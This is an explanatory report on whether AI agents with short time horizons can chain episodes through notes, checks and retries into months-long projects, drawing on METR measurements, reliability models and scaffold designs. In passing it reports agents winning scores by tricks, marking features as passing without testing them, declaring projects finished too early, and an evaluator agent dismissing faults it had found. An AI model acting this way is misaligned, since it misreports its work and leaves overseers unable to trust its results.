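# Can short AI episodes be chained into long projects?

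## What is an episode, and what does a time horizon measure?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the job or gives up. Agents write and repair programs, analyse data and run machine-learning experiments, and they succeed more often on short jobs than on long ones. Researchers express this limit as a *time horizon*, which is the length of job that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They measure a job's length by the hours a skilled person would need to do it.

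Suppose an agent has a time horizon of four hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours. A project that takes a person six months is about 250 times longer, or about 1,000 hours, using the 167-hour working month in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). One might conclude that the agent cannot carry out long projects, and therefore cannot do any harm that requires one. Kwa and colleagues' examples of dangerous work, such as developing a nuclear or biological weapon or self-replicating outside human control, are plausibly projects of that size.

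A short time horizon may not rule out long projects, because a six-month project doesn't have to be done in one episode. An agent could do a piece of the work, write down how far it got and stop, and a fresh copy could read the note and carry on. Companies finish ten-year projects even though their staff go home every evening and may leave after three years.

A 4-hour horizon must double about eight times to reach 1,000 hours, or about six months of work. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, and about every 143 days on a fit to 2024's models alone. If either trend continued, agents would reach six-month projects in three to four and a half years. If agents can chain episodes, the wait could be much shorter, since the missing part would be better notes and checks around a model that already exists.

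### Runs, windows and notes

An *episode* is one continuous run of an agent, from its starting instructions until it stops or something clears its context. The model works from its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time. The *scaffold*, which many authors call a "harness", is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, restarts it, stores its files and may divide its work. Each running copy of a model is an *instance*, and one model can run as many instances at once. *External memory* is whatever outlasts an episode and can be read by a later one, such as notes, files, the history of a code base or a database. If the four-hour agent did the six-month project, the work would take several hundred episodes joined by external memory.

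A *session* is a continuous stretch of interaction between an agent and a user, or between an agent and a program that directs it. If a programmer closes a chat on Monday and returns on Tuesday, there have been two sessions. They belong to one episode if the scaffold kept the whole working state overnight, and to two if Tuesday's agent starts with an empty context window and a page of notes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, uses "episode" more broadly, to mean one complete attempt at a task. Under that definition, the six-month project could count as a single episode, which would obscure the joins between runs, where the trouble might lie.

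Researchers tend to conflate three kinds of length. A long-horizon task needs many actions. A long-context model can attend to a lot of text in one pass. A system has long-term memory if what it learned in one session is still available in a later one. Any of these can occur without the others. A model with a small context window can work through a very long task if a scaffold summarises its progress along the way. Even with a huge window, a model carries nothing over between sessions if each one starts with an empty context.

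The six-month project is a long-horizon task. Its full record would overflow any likely context window, so it would rely on memory, which belongs to the system rather than the model. A better scaffold could therefore lengthen the projects a model can do without any change to the model. Chen and colleagues think this already happens, and that the scaffold is often the limiting factor in how long a task an agent can complete. That is their interpretation of a literature that a single annotator sorted, largely by rule, and they list how to divide credit between model and scaffold as an open measurement problem.

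### How METR obtains a horizon

Most of the numbers come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and the paper by Kwa and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each self-contained and with a result that a program can score. In the original set of 170, one very short task asks which of four files is a shell script (three seconds for a person), and one of the longer tasks asks for a thirtyfold speed-up of a tool that tests trades on past data (eight hours).
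2. Skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the same tasks as fast as they can, with no prior knowledge of the project. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where no reliable human time exists, METR uses an estimate.
3. An agent, meaning a model together with a scaffold, makes six independent attempts at each task, up to a limit on text and time. Reviewers look for runs that obtained the score by a trick, and each run ends up as a success or a failure.
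4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one. If *h* is the agent's horizon, *t* the length of a task and β a number for how steeply success falls off, then the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the curve gives a success probability of one half, whatever β is. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts β between about 0.8 and 1. At those values, an agent with a four-hour horizon would complete a 1,000-hour task in one attempt about 0.4% to 1.4% of the time. Nobody has tested the curve on tasks anywhere near that long, so this is a rough estimate of how unlikely a single run is to succeed.

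At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate averages about 50% across tasks, but it can be much higher or lower on any one task. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025), which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

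### The current values

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, gives it a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4. The four-hour agent in the example is therefore roughly a model of late 2025. METR added newer models between February and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. The same day, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which had become too easy. In September 2026, METR's list still had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and METR warns against treating the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

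METR revised the measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A six-month project contains many judgment calls, such as what to build next or whether a result is worth pursuing, so a time horizon measured on tasks with a clear right answer probably overstates how well an agent can run a whole project.

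The figures are uncertain in other ways too. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, lowering some by 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The same proportional increase in horizon can also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

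The length METR assigns to a task also depends heavily on whose hours it counts. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A four-hour task on METR's scale could take someone who knows the project 13 to 48 minutes.

Figures from inside AI companies are consistent with this. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's finding that its agents independently complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success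 only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, some forty and thirty times shorter than extrapolations from METR's data imply.

Naam's OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as models improved. The gap looks smaller at the 50% level, perhaps two hours against sixteen or more. The difference between newcomers and maintainers could account for much of that gap. Still, anyone splitting a real project into pieces for an agent should probably expect to need much shorter pieces than METR's figure suggests.

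### Working hours, running hours and calendar months

A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a human. METR says a four-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work for four hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions, so their running time is usually shorter than the horizon. It can also be far longer. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that its model Claude had worked for more than 30 hours without human intervention to build a workplace chat application. That claim is about running time, so it is consistent with a measured horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

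Calendar time is different from hours of human work. An agent three times as fast as a person would get through 1,000 hours of human work in about 330 hours, or two weeks without a break, if nothing went wrong. Running many instances at once could shorten that further. iXBT also reports that OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, or about 45 hours of work every 24 hours, which is possible only with parallel copies. Projects also take longer when they have to wait, for example for an experiment that needs a month to run or a supplier who is slow to answer. So "six months" may describe the labour in a project or the wait for its result, and a faster agent shortens only the labour.

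In METR's procedure, each attempt is a single run at a single task, and the six attempts are independent, so none builds on another's work. The procedure therefore does not test a chain of agents working over months, and the score reflects what the scaffold contributes within a run but not what it might contribute across hundreds of runs.

METR's definition of a long task deliberately excludes the work that is easiest to chain. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or AI instances could divide them up. Its example of a long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. How much of a real six-month project resembles each kind of work is an empirical question. One proposed measure, the decomposed time horizon, addresses it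 by comparing an agent with a relay of people who each get only a short turn.

### Training episodes

The word "episode" comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does. An episode is the span over which the trainer scores the model. The model attempts a task and receives a reward, and training adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. A run in use need not have the same length. A developer could train a model on one-hour tasks, and a customer could then run it for thirty hours or restart it every morning for half a year, because the training sets no technical limit on either.

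The length of training episodes affects what a model is good at. A single reward at the end of a long task carries little information about which of a thousand actions earned it. Chen and colleagues find this problem throughout the literature they survey, along with attempts to solve it by scoring the intermediate steps. Developers can therefore train models more easily for short, checkable work than for long projects whose success is slow to appear. Whether a model trained on short episodes would pursue any goal beyond the end of a run is a separate question, and we can't answer it from how long the model runs in use.

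There are three main views on whether the limit on one episode also limits the project. The first is that it does, because errors and lost context accumulate at every handoff until a long chain is no more reliable than one long run. The second is that it doesn't, because notes, checks and parallel copies let short runs add up to work of any length, much as people working in shifts do. The third is that it depends on the project, since some work divides into short pieces that someone can check, while other work requires a single worker to keep all of it in mind at once.

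## Do errors pile up over a chain of short episodes?

The view that a short horizon limits the whole project rests on multiplication. If every hour of work carries some chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of getting through many hours without one shrinks fast. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gave this idea its simplest mathematical form in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. If *H* is the agent's 50% horizon and *L* is the length of the task, then

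chance of success = 2^(−L/H)

The horizon works like a half-life, so an agent's chance of success halves with each horizon's length of work. An agent with a horizon of 10 hours would complete a 100-hour project about 0.1% of the time, since 2^(−10) is 1/1,024. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

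In this model, cutting the project into episodes makes no difference by itself. Ten 10-hour episodes, each with a 50% chance of success, all succeed with probability (1/2)^10, which is again about 0.1%. Any gain has to come from checking work between episodes and having it redone or repairing it later. Simple formulas can model how large those gains could be. Their inputs are illustrative except where a study supplies a measurement.

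### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord's formula fit the data from Kwa and colleagues' tasks about as well as METR's logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Controlled experiments mostly support the formula. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs on several kinds of task at increasing lengths. A constant failure rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length, and then their success rate collapsed. The kind of task affected the speed of decline almost as much as the choice of model did, so an agent's horizon on one kind of work may be a poor guide to its horizon on another.

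The formula does worse on short tasks. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found a quarter to a sixth. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that lets the failure rate change during a task. The chance of success becomes 2^(−(L/H)^k). The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and his estimate for people is about 0.37. With *k* at 0.6, the 10-hour agent would complete the 100-hour project about 6% of the time, about sixty times as often as under a constant rate.

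The same pattern can appear when the failure rate is constant within every task but some tasks are harder than others of the same length. The long tasks that agents complete will then mostly be the easy ones, and the average failure rate will seem to fall with length. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a METR-style curve with a gentle slope is compatible with falling, constant or rising failure rates, however precisely the curve is measured.

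Zhao then used METR's repeated runs to test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two runs at one task should both succeed as often as a single run succeeds at a task twice as long, because the total amount of work is the same. If the rate rises during a task, two short runs are more likely to both succeed than one run at a task twice as long, so the single run matches them at less than double the length. None of Zhao's main tests clearly showed a falling rate. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise. In the newer data, that result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The result also depends on a two-hour task resembling the first two hours of a four-hour task, which METR's data can't test.

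It is therefore unclear whether agents become more or less reliable as a task goes on. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks. A constant error rate is a reasonable middle assumption, but if it is wrong, whether the actual rate rises or falls matters once we split projects into short episodes.

### Checking and retrying

Suppose that a check follows every episode, and the agent starts the piece again whenever it fails. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt is right. The check passes all correct work, but it also passes a share *f* of faulty work, which is its false-accept rate. An attempt is right and accepted with probability *p*, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. So the chance that an accepted piece is right is

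p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The 10-hour agent gets a 10-hour piece right half the time. If a check lets through 5% of faulty pieces, an accepted piece is right about 95% of the time. Ten accepted pieces are then all right about 61% of the time, compared with 0.1% without checks. If we cut the project into a hundred 1-hour pieces and use the same check, each attempt is right 93% of the time and the whole project comes out right about 70% of the time.

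Cutting the project into ever shorter pieces helps less and less. A very short piece of length *d* fails with probability of about 0.69*d*/*H*, and the check misses a share *f* of those failures. Faults therefore enter the project at *f* times the original rate, and the chance that the whole project is right approaches 2^(−fL/H). This is Ord's formula with the horizon *H* replaced by *H/f*. An agent with a 10-hour horizon and a 5% false-accept rate therefore does at best as well as an agent with a 200-hour horizon, which has about a 71% chance of getting the 100-hour project right.

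Short pieces also have a price, because each attempt starts with a handoff in which the agent reads its notes and sets up its tools. Call this cost *c*. If checks are perfect, a piece of length *d* takes 2^(d/H) attempts on average, each costing *d* + *c* hours. There are *L/d* pieces, so the total is

L(1 + c/d) × 2^(d/H)

Longer pieces lose more work to failed attempts, but shorter pieces need more handoffs. The best length satisfies d² + cd = cH/0.69. With a half-hour handoff, the best length is about 2.4 hours, and the 100-hour project takes about 143 hours in total. The table compares piece lengths for the 10-hour agent. The third column uses the 5% false-accept rate, and the last column assumes perfect checks.

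| Length of each piece | Pieces | Chance the whole project is right | Expected hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 | 2% | about 103,000 |
| 10 hours | 10 | 61% | 210 |
| 2.5 hours | 40 | 69% | 143 |
| 1 hour | 100 | 70% | 161 |
| 15 minutes | 400 | 71% | 305 |

With perfect checks, the agent with a four-hour horizon should do the six-month, 1,000-hour project in pieces of about an hour and a half. This would take roughly 1,730 hours in total, or 73% more than the project itself, which is acceptable for software. But with a 5% false-accept rate, the agent's effective horizon is only 80 hours, and the finished project has about a 0.02% chance of being free of faults. To raise that chance to 50%, the check could let through only 0.4% of faulty pieces. In this model, the quality of the check matters far more than the extra work of starting over.

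Measured false-accept rates can be much higher than 5%. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined test suites for programs that language models had written. The suites caught at most about 30% of the faults, even after researchers corrected the tests using inputs known to trigger the faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour. If 70% of faulty pieces got through, the 10-hour agent's effective horizon would be about 14 hours, and the 100-hour project would come out right less than 1% of the time.

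Who writes the tests, and when, also matters. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that models tend to copy the faults in a program into the tests they write for it. Tests that models wrote after seeing faulty code caught only 14% of faults, much less than tests they wrote independently. An agent that writes a program and then tests it in the same episode may do little better than one that doesn't test. These rates are for programming exercises, and a project that already has good tests, such as a compiler for an established programming language, can do much better.

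The benefit of fine cutting also depends on whether the failure rate is constant. If the rate falls during a task (*k* = 0.6), each new episode starts again in the risky early stretch. Moving from 10-hour to 1-hour pieces then lowers the chance of a correct project from 61% to about 39%, even with the same 5% check. If the rate rises (*k* = 1.5), the same move raises the chance to about 90%. Anyone designing a chain of episodes should therefore measure the agent's reliability at several piece lengths instead of assuming that smaller is safer.

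### Repairing work later

In the retry model, an accepted piece is final. In a real project, a later episode can notice an old mistake and fix it. Suppose that errors arise at a rate *a* and the agent repairs them at a rate *b*, so that the project alternates between a sound state and a broken one. Over a long time, the share of time that the project is sound settles at

b / (a + b)

This formula does not depend on the project's length. A 10-hour horizon corresponds to about one error every 14 hours. If the agent finds and repairs an error in two hours on average, the project is sound about 88% of the time, so a 10,000-hour project is about as likely to be sound on its last day as a 100-hour one.

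This is the core of an argument that time horizons could become unbounded. If the project starts out sound, its chance of being sound at any later time never falls below *b*/(*a* + *b*). If the agent repairs errors at least as fast as it makes them, that floor is at least 50%, so the agent's 50% time horizon is infinite.

The model also implies that the change would be sudden. If we hold the error rate fixed and raise the repair rate from zero, the horizon starts at 10 hours. It reaches about 13 hours when the agent repairs errors half as fast as it makes them, 23 hours at 90% and 38 hours at 99%, and it has no limit once the two rates are equal. Measurements could therefore show modest progress until shortly before the limit disappeared. In that case, a forecast of steady doublings would be wrong, and slow growth in the horizon would not prove that agents can't recover from mistakes.

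Human performance gives some support to this picture. In the data Ord examined, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though averaging strong and weak workers together would produce a similar curve.

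The evidence on agents is mixed. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better and were less likely to repeat an action that had not worked. But agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information. Chen and colleagues report that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they have an outside source of truth, such as a test result. The repair rate therefore depends on the project as well as the agent. It may be high in software with good tests and close to zero in work where nothing reveals the mistake.

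Repair also requires that mistakes can be undone. An agent can restore an earlier version of a program, but it can't unsend an email or get back money it has spent. If a share *q* of errors is permanent, the chance of avoiding every permanent error is at most 2^(−qL/H), and the effective horizon is at most *H/q*. If one error in a hundred is permanent, the 10-hour agent's effective horizon is at most 1,000 hours. A project with frequent irreversible actions stays close to the constant-failure model no matter how good the agent is at repairs.

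### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, provide the most striking evidence that short episodes can add up. Their paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models solved it reliably only up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves.

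The system is called MAKER, and it works as follows:

1. A fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, handles each move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model returns the next move and the resulting positions. The move and the positions are the whole handoff to the next call.
3. The system throws away any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers found that such answers were more likely to be wrong.
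4. It keeps asking for answers until one of them is ahead of every other by three votes, and then commits to that move.

In this report's terms, each call is an episode one move long. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and the remaining probability falls on a single wrong answer, then the right answer wins by a margin of *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, a margin of three votes leaves about one error in a million moves, so a million-move run has only about a one-in-three chance of being perfect. A margin of four raises that chance to about 99%. The necessary margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. At this accuracy, a project a thousand times longer needs only one or two more votes per step. But the cost rises exponentially with the number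 of moves in each call, because long answers rarely match exactly and the vote takes much longer to settle.

The full run finished without a wrong move. In two separate test runs over 10,000 sampled moves before the full run, the model never got the same move wrong twice, which suggested that its errors were independent. Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of sampling and voting, for unknown reasons.

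MAKER shows that a high error rate per step need not limit the length of a chain. It is much weaker evidence about projects, because its task lacked nearly everything that makes a project hard. The researchers gave the model the strategy and defined the steps in advance. Beyond that, each call needed only the positions of the disks and the last move. Any two correct answers were identical, so votes were easy to count. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested the execution of a plan and left inventing the plan for later work. In a small follow-up, agents proposed and voted on their own ways of dividing up large multiplication problems. The researchers call the results promising, but multiplication also has a known structure.

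*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, interprets the result as a combination of dividing the work into small steps and adding redundancy, which together keep the error rate near zero at any depth. Its theory does not cover agents that debate one another, because a message in a debate can be both persuasive and wrong. Most real reviews of open-ended work are more like such a debate than a vote on where to put a disk.

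### Shared blind spots

Voting and retrying help only if a second attempt has a fair chance of avoiding the first one's mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested this with another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces on a line must swap places. They too gave the model the strategy and made a new call for every move. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time.

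Voting increases the error rate on moves where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and one wrong answer comes up 60% of the time, the right answer is first to a three-vote lead only about 23% of the time, and first to a ten-vote lead less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 with voting solved the puzzle in every run with 14 pieces a side, in none with 15 and in 96% with 16. The puzzle with 15 pieces a side takes 255 moves, while MAKER's takes about four thousand times as many. One hard move was enough to make the whole chain fail, because each call was given only the current position and could not undo earlier moves.

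Pushkin and Abbé fixed this by making the episodes slightly longer. When the first votes disagreed, the model planned eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system compared the overlapping plans. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the 15-piece puzzle every time. Planning ahead exposed moves that looked good but led to trouble later. So the best episode may be longer than the shortest possible one, even if handoffs added no overhead.

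Another weakness of voting on ordinary work is that correct answers may split the vote, since two correct programs are rarely identical. *DIANOIA* (2026) found that taking five samples and voting added only 2 percentage points on a benchmark of short programming problems and half a point on one that tests calls to software functions. Running the program against tests avoids this problem, but it can miss errors the tests don't cover.

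METR's repeated runs suggest that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Zhao cites a count from Nguyen and Fithian's study of that data, in which all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The retry formulas therefore overstate the benefit of another attempt.

Using different models helps, but how much depends on the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. On hard multiple-choice science questions, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure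 Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong, and the rate ranged from 47% down to 2% across four pairs of models. So a good choice of reviewer could remove most of the overlap, but finding one takes testing. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models tended to fail at different moves.

In the retry model, suppose that no available reviewer will notice a share *s* of an agent's faults. Adding reviewers brings the false-accept rate closer to *s* but never below it, so the effective horizon can't exceed *H/s*. If every copy of a 10-hour agent misses the same one in ten faults, the agent can't get beyond 100 hours, even with a thousand copies checking its work.

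Reviewers can also lose their independence by sharing their opinions. *POIROT* (2026) had agents investigate which part of a multi-agent system had caused a failure. When each agent first read a summary of its colleagues' suspicions, it usually kept its own suspect and added the one that others had mentioned most. In tests on TradingAgents, a multi-agent trading system, sharing the summary made the agents more unanimous, but it turned about half of the cases from right to wrong and corrected none. A shared project file could have the same effect on a chain of reviewers if each one reads the previous reviewer's verdict before looking at the work.

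Dependent errors can leave a long project more likely to succeed than independent errors would. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out sales taxes, notes that the real success rate can be above or below the product of the success rates for each step. If two steps each succeed half the time and fail on the same hard cases, both succeed 50% of the time, compared with 25% if their failures were independent. When failures are concentrated in the same hard cases, most projects may succeed while a few fail even when retried, so the average success rate would be a misleading guide to any particular project.

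### When the instructions are wrong

All of these models assume that each piece has correct instructions. A check normally compares the work with what the agent was asked to do. If a planner misunderstands the goal or words an assignment badly, the project can fail even if every piece passes its check.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates from 1,012 annotated runs of systems in which agents give each other work that about one brief in sixteen led to work that missed what the sender wanted. At that rate, all forty briefs in a project of forty pieces would be understood as intended only about 8% of the time. The true figure is probably better. Runs that go wrong tend to contain extra handoffs, which inflates the estimated failure rate, and most of the evidence that failures rise with the number of briefs came from one system. A poor brief also doesn't always ruin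 the piece.

He's analysis shows why the planner's own mistakes are the most serious. A worker's confusion disappears when its episode ends, unless it gets into the result. The planner's context persists through the whole project, so a mistake that enters it can affect every later assignment. Retrying a piece doesn't fix the mistake, because each new worker receives the same faulty brief. To catch it, a person or agent has to compare the finished pieces with the original goal, using a source for that goal other than the planner's notes.

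## What must notes and files carry from one episode to the next?

The error calculation included only the time a handoff takes, but a handoff can also fail. If the notes don't mention that a method has failed, the new instance may spend its whole episode trying it again.

### One restart, step by step

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a scaffold that builds a whole application, such as a copy of Slack, over many episodes. The first instance, the initializer, writes the files that all later instances will use. These include a feature list, a progress file, a setup script and a Git repository, which keeps every saved version of the code with a short message about each change. Each entry in the feature list describes a feature, gives steps for verifying it and records whether it passes.

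Every later episode follows the same routine:

1. The scaffold starts an instance with an empty context window and gives it standing instructions.
2. The instance reads the Git history and the progress file to find out what earlier episodes did.
3. It runs the setup script, which includes basic tests, so it learns early on if the previous episode left the program broken.
4. It picks one feature that doesn't pass yet.
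5. It writes the code for that feature and tests it.
6. It saves the code to Git, marks the feature as passing and adds an entry to the progress file.
7. It stops, and the scaffold starts the next instance.

The routine addresses two failures that Anthropic had seen. Even with compaction, agents tried to build the whole application at once, ran out of context partway through and left broken code with no explanation. Later, a new instance would see that much of the application existed and declare the project finished. Working on one feature at a time prevents the first failure, and the feature list prevents the second, because a new instance can see which items still fail. A summary of the post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, mentions a list of more than 200 features.

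An agent could still declare the project finished too early by editing the list. To prevent this, Anthropic's rule is that agents may change only the field that records a pass and may not remove or edit the tests, according to notes on the method titled *harnesses and long horizon*. The team chose JSON for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite it, according to AI Engineer's (2026) page for a conference talk. The pass field remains a weak point because agents often marked features as complete without testing them in the running application. A wrong pass mark is a false accept recorded in the project's files, and it leaves later episodes no reason to check that feature again.

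### Separate files for the goal, the plan and the record

In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Anthropic split the work among three kinds of instance. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator built the application, and an evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and graded it. The instances communicated by writing files that others read and replied to.

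The planner's specification defines what the generator must deliver but deliberately leaves out technical detail, because Anthropic's engineer worried that an error in a detail would spread to everything the generator built on it. Before each stage of work, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until they agreed on a written contract. One contract had 27 criteria for a single part of the program. The specification lasts through the whole project but prescribes relatively little, which limits the damage from the planner's mistakes, which He found to be the most serious kind.

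The engineer gave this system and a single agent the same one-sentence request to build a program for making simple video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in the finished game didn't respond to the keyboard. The three-part system planned 16 features over ten stages and produced a game that worked, but it cost more than 20 times as much. This was only one comparison, and the engineer who built the scaffold judged the results. The evaluator also needed several rounds of adjustment, because in early runs it found real faults but then dismissed them and approved the work.

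OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a similar set of files for a different kind of run. An OpenAI employee gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, an empty repository and asked it to build a design tool. The agent worked from four files:

- The specification contained the goals, the things not to build, the constraints and a definition of "done".
- The plan divided the work into milestones, each with acceptance tests, and told the agent to repair a failed test before moving on. It also had room for notes on past decisions, so that the agent would not keep switching between alternatives.
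- The runbook told the agent how to work, for example to keep each change small.
- The status file recorded what was finished, what came next, which decisions the agent had made and why, and known faults.

The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The employee credits the files with keeping the agent on the original goal. Nobody ran the same job without the files, so we can't tell how much they contributed. The run also had no restarts, so it doesn't test whether a fresh instance could have picked up the project from the files alone.

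Both companies keep the goal and the record of progress in separate files. Agents constantly rewrite their progress notes and may change something by accident each time. Keeping the goal in a specification that no agent edits protects it from these changes.

### What each kind of memory loses

When a project outgrows one context window, a scaffold can clear the window and restart from files, as in Anthropic's routine. It can instead use compaction, which replaces the earlier record with a summary so the same run can continue. Or it can store the whole record outside the window and retrieve the parts that seem relevant.

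A fresh start from files loses anything that earlier instances didn't write down, but it gives the new instance a cleared context window, which older models needed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early as it neared what it took to be the limit of its context, a habit the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't solve the problem, because the same run continued, but clearing the window did. The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely lacked the habit, so Anthropic removed the restarts and relied on compaction. With Claude Opus 4.6, the generator agent worked coherently for over two hours without dividing the job into stages. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the restarts as an example of how a scaffold's assumptions about a model can become outdated. Better models seem to need fewer handoffs for a project of a given length, though a six-month project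 would still need some.

Compaction keeps the run going but loses details whose importance appears only later, and the loss can be hard to notice. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Tencent, where researchers were training a model to carry out long tasks on a computer's command line. In one training campaign, the summary length they requested was too long for the space available, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The system fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had already finished, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limits.

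The 98.3% comes from one faulty setting and isn't a general failure rate for compaction. But the campaign kept producing runs and rewards despite the fault. Yang and colleagues point out that longer runs can also mean agents are doing more useful work, so someone has to read what an agent remembers after each compaction to find the fault. In a chain of several hundred episodes, the same fault could waste a lot of work before anyone checked.

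Retrieval systems keep everything, so the difficulty is finding the right passage. Most rank stored passages by how closely they resemble the current request. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a hotel and doesn't mention using a wheelchair. The request doesn't resemble the stored fact about the wheelchair, so the system may never retrieve it, and the agent may book a hotel that the user can't use. A project has many facts like this, such as a supplier's closure in August or a client's ban on a software library, and the instance that needs them doesn't know to search for them.

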